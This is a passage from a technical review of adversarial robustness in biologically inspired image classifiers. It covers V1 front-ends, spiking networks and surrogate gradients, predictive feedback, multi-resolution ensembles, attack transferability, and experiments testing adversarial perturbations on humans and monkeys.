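| Wavelet | Fixed (0.1) | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Wavelet | Variance equal to response | 58.6 | 4.1 | 22.9 |
| None, adversarially trained | None | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

The V1 model's accuracy of 9.5% is very low for a dataset with ten classes, since a program that gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack. The wavelet front-end with fixed noise of 0.1 had nearly the same clean accuracy as the V1 model and correctly classified more than twice as many images under projected gradient descent. A network can therefore gain this kind of robustness without any data from monkeys.

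It is less clear that wavelets are the better filters. With neuron-like noise, which varies with the response, the wavelet model did worse than the V1 model at the same clean accuracy. Su and Kempe also gave the V1 model fixed noise, and its accuracy under projected gradient descent fell to almost zero. They concluded that this front-end needs neuron-like noise. But their fixed noise was much weaker, with a standard deviation of at most 0.35, while their settings for the neuron-like noise imply at least 0.76. Fixed noise lowered the wavelet model's clean accuracy by 20 to 40 points but hardly changed the V1 model's. A fair comparison of the filters would require noise that is equally strong relative to each front-end's signal.

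AutoAttack normally finds more errors than a single simple attack such as projected gradient descent, but it left the noisy V1 model with almost three times the accuracy. Su and Kempe used the version meant for random models, which averages gradients, and they do not explain the result. Noise is the likely reason, because AutoAttack gave higher accuracy than projected gradient descent for every noisy model they tested and lower accuracy for every model without noise. AutoAttack's gradient attacks shorten their steps when the loss seems to have stopped rising, whereas projected gradient descent takes all its steps regardless. They also save the most successful image found so far. In a noisy model, a lucky draw of the noise can make a poor perturbation look successful, and the saved image may then fail to mislead the model on the next draw.

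The V1 model has a robust accuracy of 9.5%, the best wavelet model 24.8% and the adversarially trained network 26.2%, based on each model's lowest score under either attack. The first two scores could fall further under an attack designed for those models.

Su and Kempe changed the dataset, the network and the budget at once, so their experiment can't show which change removed the V1 model's advantage. Their network was also so small that even adversarial training left it far less robust than the best CIFAR-10 models. A later study, however, tested the V1 front-end at larger budgets on its original dataset and network.

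### Larger budgets and an added retina

In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) attacked ImageNet models with four L∞ budgets. They also built a model with an extra stage before V1. The table shows percentage accuracy under projected gradient descent.

| Budget | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With V1 | With retina stage and V1 |
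|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 23.4 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| 1/255 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 38.8 |
| 4/255 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 16/255 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The perturbation budget alone can explain most of the disagreement. With the original dataset and the same type of network, the V1 front-end helps at 1/255 but is nearly useless at 4/255, where the best adversarially trained models still classify well over half of the images correctly. The transfer attacks on commercial models described earlier used 16/255, and neither front-end retained any accuracy at that budget in this white-box test.

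The added stage imitates the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. It first subtracts the average brightness of the image from every value and divides by that average, so that a scene at half the brightness gives the same output. It then applies filters that compare each point with its surroundings, divides their response by the local contrast, and adds noise.

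An earlier version had no noise. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) tested it on small photographs with blur, noise and similar faults. The retina stage improved accuracy by about 12% relative to an ordinary network, and the retina and V1 stages together improved it by about 18%. The tests did not include adversarial attacks.

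In the 2025 study, the researchers removed one part of the model at a time and repeated the six weakest attacks. The full model averaged 53.8% accuracy under these attacks. Without the V1 stage, it averaged 51.8% and was slightly more accurate on clean images. Without the noise in the retina stage, it averaged 48.5%, even though the researchers had increased the V1 noise to compensate. A model with only the noisy V1 stage averaged 50.5%, so the two noisy stages give about the same protection when used alone.

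For surveillance, accuracy on ordinary poor footage may matter more than adversarial robustness. The combined front-end raised average accuracy on degraded images from 38.8% to 41.9%, but lowered it from 36.1% to 30.6% for simulated weather such as snow and fog, a drawback for outdoor cameras. Adding training on varied image distortions raised the overall average to 53.2%.

Other researchers have added more details of the visual system. Mohammed, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) report in *Integrating Non-Classical Receptive Fields of the Primary Visual Cortex into CNNs* that modelling how the surroundings of a spot influence a V1 neuron's response to it improves adversarial robustness.

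The much stronger result in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is mostly due to gradient masking. The researchers put a filter in front of a ResNet-50 to simulate the direct electrical connections between neighbouring light-sensitive cells, which smooth the image. With the filter, the network kept 47.5% accuracy on grey-scale CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent, and 83.1% after training on noisy images. But the attack did not compute gradients through the filter. When the researchers rewrote the filter so that the attack could do this, the advantage disappeared.

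Yue and colleagues accept that the filter probably hides the true gradient, but point out that the cortex sends no signals back to the retina either. That is a poor argument for using the filter as a defence, because an attacker who has the model can compute the gradient whether or not a brain could.

### Whether the match with V1 matters

To test whether resembling V1 causes the robustness, Dapello and colleagues made the front-end's filters less realistic by drawing their properties evenly from the biological range instead of following the monkey data. If the resemblance were the cause, accuracy under attack should have fallen, but it changed by 0.4 points, less than the variation between training runs.

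The evidence is more favourable to biology for ordinary image faults. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) repeated the comparison on small photographs without the noise stage. Accuracy on degraded images was 8.72% lower with evenly drawn filters than with filters that followed the monkey data, which cancelled the front-end's entire benefit. The evenly drawn set gave much more influence to fine-striped filters of a kind that the biological set lacks. The study did not test adversarial attacks, so its claim that matching V1 is "necessary" applies only to faults such as blur and noise.

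The original correlation is also weaker in comparisons across many networks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack on 118 models and compared the results with scores for similarity to biological vision. In a larger version with 144 models, published in January 2026, average similarity to recorded brain activity explained 9% of the variation in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25/255, compared with 72% for the original correlation of 0.85. At 1/255 it explained 3%, which could be due to chance.

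The two figures are not directly comparable, because the average covers several visual areas and many kinds of test, while Dapello and colleagues used one set of V1 neurons. In the 118-model version, a test of V1 responses to textures was among the best predictors of robustness. In the larger version, the best neural predictor at 1/255 was a similar test for V2, the next visual area. Robust networks may well process texture more like the brain does, but this is a much narrower claim than saying that brain-like networks are robust.

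Hoak and colleagues left out all seven models with a V1 front-end because AutoAttack would not run on them, and suggested that earlier studies had overestimated their robustness. However, excluding the models does not show that their robustness was overestimated. The checks by Dapello and colleagues make severe masking unlikely at small budgets, and the results at 4/255 show directly where the protection ends.

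### Learning from recordings

A network can also learn from brain activity, with no hand-built front-end. Dapello and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Zhe Li and others, who trained networks on grey-scale CIFAR images while pushing the networks' internal values towards those of mouse V1. This made the networks more robust to random noise and white-box attacks. It is hard to tell which property of the mouse brain helped, since the training transfers everything at once. In 2021, Shahd Safarani and colleagues trained a network to classify images and predict monkeys' neural responses at the same time.

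Networks that predict brain activity well can still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* tested networks that predict human brain scans from photographs. The networks predicted the responses of high-level visual areas to new images well, but changing pixel values by at most 3/255 often altered their predictions dramatically. The networks differed much more in vulnerability than in accuracy.

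*Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* found that adversarial training made encoding models more robust but worse at predicting brain scans. Among the networks that Dapello and colleagues compared, by contrast, the adversarially trained ones had predicted monkey V1 best. The results may differ because Dapello and colleagues used data from single neurons in V1, while the scans covered later visual areas and each measurement averaged over many neurons.

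## Spiking, recurrent and multi-resolution networks

The V1 front-ends imitate one area of the brain. Other researchers have borrowed broader features of biological vision, such as the pulses that neurons exchange, the feedback between brain areas, and the way the eye samples a scene. Networks with these features are difficult to attack with standard tools, but they may still be as easy to mislead by other means.

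### Units that fire or stay silent

At each time step, a unit in a spiking neural network outputs either a pulse or nothing, as a biological neuron does, whereas a unit in an ordinary network outputs a continuous value. Spiking networks are attractive mainly because they use little energy. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) cite a measurement in which a spiking network used 102 millijoules to classify a CIFAR-10 image and a conventional network used 1,035. They knew of no spiking network in a role where an attack would do direct harm.

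The usual unit adds up its inputs over time and leaks part of the total at each step:

$$V_t=\lambda V_{t-1}+\sum_i w_i s_{i,t}-\vartheta\,o_{t-1},\qquad o_t=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }V_t\ge\vartheta\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

V is the unit's potential, λ the share it keeps from the previous step, s the incoming pulses, w their weights, ϑ the threshold and o the output. After the unit emits a pulse, its potential drops by ϑ.

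Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the weighted input is 0.60 at every step. The potential rises to 0.60, 0.90 and 1.05, so the unit fires at the third step. With an input of 0.58 it still fires at the third step, and the next layer receives the same pulse. Researchers therefore expected spiking networks to resist adversarial perturbations. *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) reported that they did, and that fewer time steps and more leak made them more robust, but it tested only gradient-based attacks.

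In the same example, an input of 0.57 brings the potential to only 0.9975 at the third step, and the pulse comes one step later. A tiny change can therefore have a large effect on any unit close to its threshold. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) attributes much of the vulnerability to such units and proposes a training method that reduced their number by 40%. Without a defence, its network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a one-step attack was 5.92%. Like ordinary networks, spiking networks are more vulnerable to computed changes than to random ones. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (2024) found that they withstood large random perturbations but not small adversarial ones.

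### Choosing a substitute gradient

The output of a spiking unit is a step function of its potential, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along each path through the network, so the gradient is zero for every weight and every pixel, and neither training nor a gradient attack can use it.

Developers get round this with a substitute gradient (usually called a surrogate gradient, though it has nothing to do with surrogate models). The network still fires or stays silent as before, but in the backward pass the program pretends that the step was a smooth curve. One common choice is based on the arctangent:

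$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial V}\approx\frac{1}{1+\pi^2(V-\vartheta)^2}.$$

With a threshold of 1, the surrogate slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.91 at a potential of 0.9 and 0.09 at a potential of 0. Units close to firing therefore have the most influence on the gradient. The developer uses these slopes to adjust the weights, and the attacker uses them to adjust the pixels.

Many curves work for training, but attacks are much more sensitive to the choice of curve. Xu and colleagues ran the same gradient attack from the AutoAttack package with seven substitutes, at a budget of about 8/255. The table shows their success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent, counting only images the network classified correctly before the attack. All three networks have the VGG-16 design. The second started as a conventional network whose weights the developers copied into spiking units. The third uses HIRE, a training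 method that adds computed noise to the images between time steps.

| Substitute | Trained directly with spikes | Converted | Trained with HIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6 | 94.1 | 91.1 |
| Error function | 90.6 | 93.1 | 80.7 |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9 | 93.5 | 80.7 |
| Sigmoid | 78.8 | 41.7 | 65.8 |
| Rectangle | 75.1 | 90.2 | 69.1 |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6 | 21.8 | 31.3 |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4 | 83.5 | 93.6 |

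The network in the first column classifies 89.2% of clean images correctly. Its measured robust accuracy is about 74% when tested with only the fast sigmoid, level with the best adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10, but about 5% with the arctangent. One possible reason is that the fast sigmoid gives a lot of weight to units that no small change could make fire. At a distance of 1 from the threshold, its slope is still 40% of its peak, compared with 9% for the arctangent.

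No single substitute works best in every case. The piecewise exponential was among the weakest on CIFAR-10 but slightly beat the arctangent on two ImageNet networks at the smallest budget. The substitute used in the network's own training is not always the strongest choice either. HIRE's own rule gave the most successful attack on CIFAR-10 (98.5%), but on CIFAR-100 it succeeded on 68.0% of images, compared with 95.9% for the piecewise linear substitute.

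These differences cast doubt on earlier comparisons with conventional networks. *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (2023) reported that an attack with a budget of 0.01 reduced a conventional network's accuracy by 43% and a spiking network's by only 22%. At a similar budget, 0.0124, Xu and colleagues raised the attack success rate on one spiking network from 5.1% to 67.1% just by changing the substitute.

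A more recent claim of natural robustness has the same problem. Luu and Luu (2025), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, attacked undefended spiking networks with seven gradient steps at 8/255. A 50-layer SEW ResNet kept 40.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost 18 points more than the best adversarially trained spiking network they compared it with. They attribute this to sparse gradients, which have many zero values. When they replaced max pooling, which passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each window, with average pooling, which spreads it over all of them, accuracy under attack fell to 33.29% and clean accuracy rose by two points.

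Luu and Luu read this as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, though they concede that misleading gradients may have affected their results. Gradient masking would produce the same pattern, because an attack works better when it receives more of the gradient. Xu and colleagues attacked an 18-layer SEW ResNet at nearly the same budget and succeeded on up to 93.0% of the images, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 6%, while Luu and Luu reported 34.33% for their own 18-layer version. The two versions receive images in different forms, and Luu and Luu's network converts each brightness value into a series of pulses worth a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. This extra conversion may further hinder the attack.

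Attackers can also use average firing rates instead of individual pulses. Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, observed that the layers of deep spiking networks communicate mostly through how often units fire. Their attack therefore treats a unit that fires at three of ten steps as having the value 0.3, and computes gradients from these averages. In the newest evaluation, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised attack success across many training schemes, designs and types of unit. They concluded, in line with older evaluations, that researchers had significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks.

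Adversarial training helps spiking networks. Xu and colleagues attacked a spiking ResNet-18 trained with a method that adds images from a diffusion model to the training set. Their most successful attack fooled the network on 56.0% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. However, its clean accuracy was only 66.8%, so its robust accuracy was about 29%, well below the 44% of the conventional network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017.

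### Transfer to and from spiking networks

Xu and colleagues also measured how well attacks transfer between twelve networks on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 8/255. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly, ran four standard attacks on the surrogate, using the arctangent substitute where needed, and reported the highest success rate. The table shows some of these rates in per cent, with surrogates in rows and victims in columns.

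| Surrogate | SEW ResNet (spiking) | VGG-16 (spiking, trained directly) | VGG-16 (spiking, converted) | VGG-16 (conventional) | ViT-L (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW ResNet | 92.0 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 4.8 |
| VGG-16, trained directly | 15.3 | 89.9 | 46.6 | 44.0 | 6.5 |
| VGG-16, converted | 13.6 | 42.4 | 57.6 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| VGG-16, conventional | 14.4 | 65.4 | 98.6 | 83.9 | 10.9 |
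| ViT-L | 8.1 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 9.9 | 99.0 |

Converting a network to spikes does not protect it against an attacker who has the original. Perturbations computed on the conventional VGG-16 misled the converted version on 98.6% of images, more than any attack computed on the converted network, which suggests gradient masking. The white-box attack's 57.6% success rate is also doubtful, because perturbations computed on a five-time-step version of the same network misled the ten-step version on 96.8% of images, and the separate test of substitutes reached 94.1% on a converted VGG-16.

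Adversarial perturbations transferred poorly between spiking networks and vision transformers in both directions. Those generated on the spiking networks caused the three transformers to misclassify at most 10.1% of images, and those generated on the transformers caused the spiking networks to misclassify 8.1% to 21.9%. Spiking is probably not the reason, because transfer between the conventional VGG-16 and ViT-L was just as low.

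Xu and colleagues conclude that conventional networks and directly trained spiking networks rarely share weaknesses, but their figures support this only for the SEW ResNet. The directly trained spiking VGG-16 misclassified 65.4% of the images perturbed to fool a conventional VGG-16 and 67.2% of those perturbed to fool a conventional ResNet-20.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023), an ImageNet study with twice the budget, found much more transfer from a vision transformer. Yu and colleagues used a momentum-based attack on the transformer and tested the resulting images on other networks. The perturbations misled two converted spiking networks on 62.3% and 80.2% of images, but a conventional VGG-16 on only 39.3% and a ResNet-50 on 21.6%. They infer that spiking networks are intrinsically vulnerable because tiny changes in the input can greatly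 alter the output.

Some of those failures would probably have occurred without an attack, because Yu and colleagues selected images that their surrogates classified correctly, and none of the surrogates was a spiking network. The network with the 80.2% failure rate also failed on 57.3% of images after a plain iterated attack on the transformer and on 53.8% after the same attack on a ResNet-50. Since the choice of surrogate made so little difference, the network may have been misclassifying many of the images anyway, or reacting to any disturbance of that size.

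### Random connections for learning

Backpropagation sends error signals back through the same weights that carried the image forward. Biological neurons have no known way to do this, so some researchers train networks with more local rules. One such rule, feedback alignment, sends the error signals back through fixed random weights, and networks can still learn. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, trained a small spiking network on CIFAR-10 to 71.2% accuracy with feedback alignment, compared with 74.5% with backpropagation.

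A standard attack that uses a network's own backward connections computes the wrong gradient when the weights of those connections are random. Lin and Sengupta showed this by randomizing the backward weights one layer at a time. The one-step attack weakened with each layer until four were random. Locally trained networks therefore looked more robust on still images and on gesture recordings from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of frames.

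To compute the gradient properly, Lin and Sengupta copy the trained weights into a second network with ordinary backpropagation, compute the perturbation there and test it on the original. They describe this as transfer, but the copy gives the same answer as the original for every image, so the method is a white-box attack. It was stronger than the standard attacks on all the datasets.

Under the corrected attack, only recurrence remained a possible advantage. In the recurrent networks, each layer also received its own pulses from the previous time step. These networks usually lost less accuracy than the others, except after feedback alignment on CIFAR-10. However, the only iterated attack had three steps of 0.07 each. At a budget of 8/255, a step that large moves every pixel value to one edge of its permitted range, so the attack could not make fine corrections. Testing whether recurrence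 helps would require a longer attack with smaller steps and several substitute gradients.

### Feedback that refines an estimate

In the visual system, signals also travel from later areas back to earlier ones. According to the theory of predictive coding, the later areas predict what the earlier ones should report, and the brain adjusts its estimate until prediction and report agree. In its simplest form, a network that imitates this updates a value r in an early layer by

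$$r_{t+1}=r_t+\eta\,(p_t-r_t),$$

where p is the prediction from a later layer and η is the size of the correction.

Suppose a perturbation has raised a value from 1.0 to 1.4, and η is 0.25. If the later layer correctly predicts 1.0, the value falls to 1.3 and then to 1.225, so feedback gradually removes the perturbation. But if the later layer already wrongly predicts 1.8, the value rises to 1.5 and then to 1.575, so feedback reinforces the mistake. An attacker who knows about the feedback will try to cause this second case.

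*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020) built a convolutional network of this kind and reported better robustness on clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, with further gains from adversarial training. *Predify* (2021) added predictive feedback to existing deep networks without adversarial training and reported that this made targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong answer, less successful. A network that resists targeted attacks may still be vulnerable to untargeted ones, which succeed if the network gives any wrong answer.

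To test a predictive network properly, the attacker has to compute the gradient through every round of feedback. Fooling only the first pass is little evidence of how the network will classify the image after ten rounds. Diffusion purifiers also refine an image step by step, and the best-known one lost much of its reported robustness when researchers attacked the whole process. The reported gains of predictive networks are weak evidence of robustness until the networks have withstood attacks of that kind at a perturbation size of 8/255.

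### Several glances at one image

The eye sees fine detail only at the point where it is fixated, and it moves several times a second. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, imitated this with two models. The first sampled the image densely around a fixation point and more sparsely farther away. The second cut out four regions of increasing size around the point and shrank them all to the size of the smallest. Both averaged the network's scores over five fixation points.

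Reddy and colleagues computed gradients through the whole procedure. At budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the models improved accuracy under attack by up to about 30 percentage points. At larger budgets they made little difference. On CIFAR-10 they did worse than adversarial training, and their accuracy fell to about 0% at a budget of 0.05. The gain seems real but small, much like that of the V1 front-end.

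In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan made much stronger claims for a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It imitates repeated glances by making several copies of an image at different resolutions, each with random noise and small shifts in position and colour. A single network processes the copies together. Small classifiers attached to several of its layers each score the labels, on the theory that a perturbation that fools the last layer may not fool the earlier ones.

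The defence combines these scores with a rule called CrossMax, which keeps one confident layer from dominating the result. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each label's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that label's scores. Each label's final score is its third-highest remaining value across the layers.

A smaller example uses three layers and takes the second-highest value for each label. The first layer scores "car" at 5 and "person" at 3, the second scores them at 4 and 3, and the third, which has been misled, scores them at 2 and 9. The averages are 3.7 for "car" and 5 for "person", so a plain average wrongly picks "person". After the first subtraction, the scores are 0, 0 and −7 for "car" and −2, −1 and 0 for "person". The second subtraction changes nothing because the highest score for each label is already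 0. The second-highest values are 0 for "car" and −1 for "person", so "car" wins.

The defence looked convincing at first because it kept high accuracy on clean images, needed no adversarial training, and did well under AutoAttack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also optimised a blank image for a label, with no limit on the change, and the result resembled the object. Robust models often have this property, so it suggested that the gradients were sound.

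Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. The loss around an image had many sharp spikes, and most vanished when the researchers held the random changes fixed. They also retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found that example for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to test the defence properly.

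Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack from known techniques. The main one was to compute the perturbation with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then test it on the complete defence. CrossMax selects single scores, so a gradient through it leaves out most of the layers, and a small change to the image can change which scores it selects. The table shows accuracy in per cent at 8/255 as they added each technique.

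| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random changes | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result from two separate attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The final figures are about 11% and 14%. They are based on 100 images per dataset, so they could be off by several points, but not by enough for the original claim to hold. The evaluation covers the version without adversarial training because the developers had not released the adversarially trained versions.

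The first version of this evaluation overstated how badly the defence failed. A bug made each stage of the attack measure the perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake, and the team corrected its figures and added results from a second group that had attacked the defence independently. For the new version, the researchers saved the final images to disk and checked them with a separate program, which would be a sensible precaution in any evaluation of this kind.

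### Low transfer without robustness

An unusual architecture can reduce the transfer of attacks from other networks even when it adds no robustness. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, white-box attacks misled the SEW ResNet on 92.0% of images, so its gradients were usable, but perturbations generated on the six conventional networks and transformers misled it on only 8.1% to 15.2%. Its weaknesses evidently differ from theirs. Spikes alone do not explain this, since the spiking VGG-16 shared most of its weaknesses with conventional networks.

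For the converted networks, the locally trained networks and "Ensemble everything everywhere", an attacker did better by computing the perturbation on a simpler version of the same model, without the spikes, the random feedback or CrossMax, respectively. These features had interfered with the robustness test but left most of the weaknesses in place.

Even the SEW ResNet's low transfer rates may not hold against a determined attacker. Xu and colleagues used four basic attacks, and newer methods transfer far better between dissimilar networks, at least with larger budgets. An attacker who suspects that the target is an unusual network can also train a similar one as a surrogate.

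Combining dissimilar models does not solve the problem if the attacker has both. Xu and colleagues developed an attack that adds up the gradients of several models, adjusts their weights as it runs, and tries different substitutes at each step. For the SEW ResNet and ViT-L, the combined attack fooled both models on 96.8% of images, compared with 12.5% for the best attack computed on only one of them. Adversarially trained pairs held up better, and for one such pair the combined attack raised the rate from 8.6% to 25.4%. Separate attacks had fooled one member of that pair on 56.0% of images and the other on all of them, so a better combined attack could probably go higher.

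## Whether the same perturbations affect people and monkeys

Researchers who build networks that imitate the brain, for example with front-ends modelled on V1, assume that biological vision resists adversarial perturbations. People do recognise most of the perturbed images that mislead ordinary networks, but attackers used networks, not brains, to compute those perturbations. Since 2018, researchers have tested people and monkeys with perturbations intended to affect them.

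Perturbations as small as 2/255 slightly bias people's choices. People make outright errors mainly when the perturbation comes from an adversarially trained network and is large enough to add parts of another object to the picture. Neurons in monkeys respond strongly to almost invisible changes, but nobody has shown that the animals' perception stays the same when this happens.

### Brief glimpses

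Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked 38 people to choose between two labels for a photograph: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. They computed targeted perturbations on ten networks at once, adding a layer that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does. The perturbations pushed each image towards the opposite label and were large enough for people to notice (32/255). Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns. This gave the brain little time to send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones.

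As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it kept its strength but no longer matched the image. People made more mistakes with the upright version. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate with the upright version than on clean images, and 22 were less accurate with it than with the upside-down version.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reported 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than in the control. This figure probably comes from the same data as the earlier paper, since the number of participants matches in every group and all seven members of the earlier team worked on the later paper. The two papers should therefore count as one result, not as a finding and its replication.

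A perturbation could cause more errors simply by hiding useful details. To test for this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people images for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted label significantly more than half the time, so the perturbation carried some information about that label.

With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback between brain areas might protect them. They also raised the possibility that people remain vulnerable, but that perturbations computed on networks without feedback do not transfer to a brain that has time to use feedback.

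A later test suggests that viewing time may matter less than this. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. That difference is within the range measured for brief glimpses. The researchers accept that some of the original effect may have occurred because the perturbation obscured parts of the image.

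### Slight biases with unlimited time

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of nearly identical pictures made from the same photograph, so its real content could not affect which one they chose. People could look for as long as they liked. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255, and each experiment had just under 400 participants. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of choices that matched the perturbation, which would be 50% if people were guessing.

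| Example of a question | Perturbations compared | Matching choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which cat looks more like a cat? | Towards "cat" and away from "cat" | 53–55 |
| Which omelette looks more like a cat? | Towards "cat" and a mirror image of the same perturbation | 55–57 |
| Which omelette looks more like a cat? | Towards "cat" and towards another label | 55–57 |

In the last of these experiments, at a perturbation size of 2/255, people's choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to compute the perturbations. If the perturbation determines a share q of the choices and the rest are guesses that match half the time, the matching rate is q + (1 − q)/2. The perturbation would then have determined about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's.

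The bias is well established, since it appeared in all three experiments and for every target class. But people made relatively few errors when classifying single images, even at 16/255. Reviewing an alert is much more like that task than like choosing which of two omelette pictures looks more like a cat.

How much people appear to agree with networks also depends on the questions researchers ask. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can anticipate the labels that networks give to adversarial images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, and found that agreement fell to near chance after controlling the choice of images and answers. Neither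 result shows that people misperceive the images, because someone can guess a network's label without believing it is correct.

### Neurons in monkeys

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, looked for sensitivity to adversarial perturbations in the brain itself. They recorded from 21 sites in one macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. Each electrode picks up several neighbouring neurons, so the results describe small groups of neurons rather than single cells.

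They measured the sensitivity of each site as

$$\tilde s(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\,|r(x+\delta)-r(x)|\Big],$$

where r is the site's response to an image, σ is the standard deviation of its responses to many clean images, and the average runs over images x. If a site's responses normally vary by 40 pulses per second and the worst perturbation changes them by 60 on average, the sensitivity is 1.5. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare a neuron with a unit in a network.

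To find the perturbations, the researchers fitted an adversarially trained network to the monkey's responses and then attacked it. They showed the monkey the resulting images, refitted the network to the new responses and repeated this over six days. For perturbations with an L2 size of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The true difference between the neurons and the adversarially trained networks could be larger, because the attacks on the networks used their exact gradients while those on the monkey used only an approximate model.

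Neurons in this area respond more strongly to some kinds of object than to others. Perturbations with an average L2 size of 4.0 made sites respond as strongly to images from their least preferred category as to images from their most preferred one. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this is the same size as changing every value by about 2.6/255. At a size of 10, the sites fired 310 times per second on average, compared with 216 for images from their most preferred categories, but the perturbed images usually did not look like those categories.

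In a separate test, 50 people saw two images for 100 milliseconds each and judged whether they were identical. With the smallest perturbations, which had a size of 1, they were right 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended the method to three monkeys and about ten sites at a time. They chose a combination of sites in advance and tried to raise activity there without changing it at the other sites. Activity at the chosen sites typically rose by 2.7 standard deviations, and a site's normal range from lowest to highest is about four. The intended effect was 2.6 times as large as the side effects.

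An animal may still perceive an image correctly even if some of its neurons are sensitive to the perturbation. Inferior temporal cortex has roughly ten million neurons, and recognition may depend on so many of them that disturbing a few has little effect. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct such errors across the population of neurons or in a later area, but also that object recognition may be less robust than it seems. Neither monkey study can show which explanation is right, because the animals only had to look at the images, not report what they saw.

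### When people name the wrong object

Perturbations computed on ordinary networks rarely change what people report when they have enough time. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tried to make human faces look like monkey faces. They showed each image for about a second to online raters and recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys. Adversarial images computed on 14 networks had essentially no effect on the raters or the neurons, even with changes of about 28/255 per value.

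The researchers had more success with a network fitted to the responses of 22 neurons in one of the monkeys. At the same budget, its perturbations made people classify 64% of the human faces as monkeys. Yuan and colleagues estimated that the method that worked best on people would mislead them on half the images at a mean squared error of 750, compared with 2.1 for networks. Because this measure squares the changes, the estimate means that people tolerated perturbations about 19 times as large. Yuan and colleagues think it probably overstates the gap, since it is much easier to find the best perturbation against a network than against a person.

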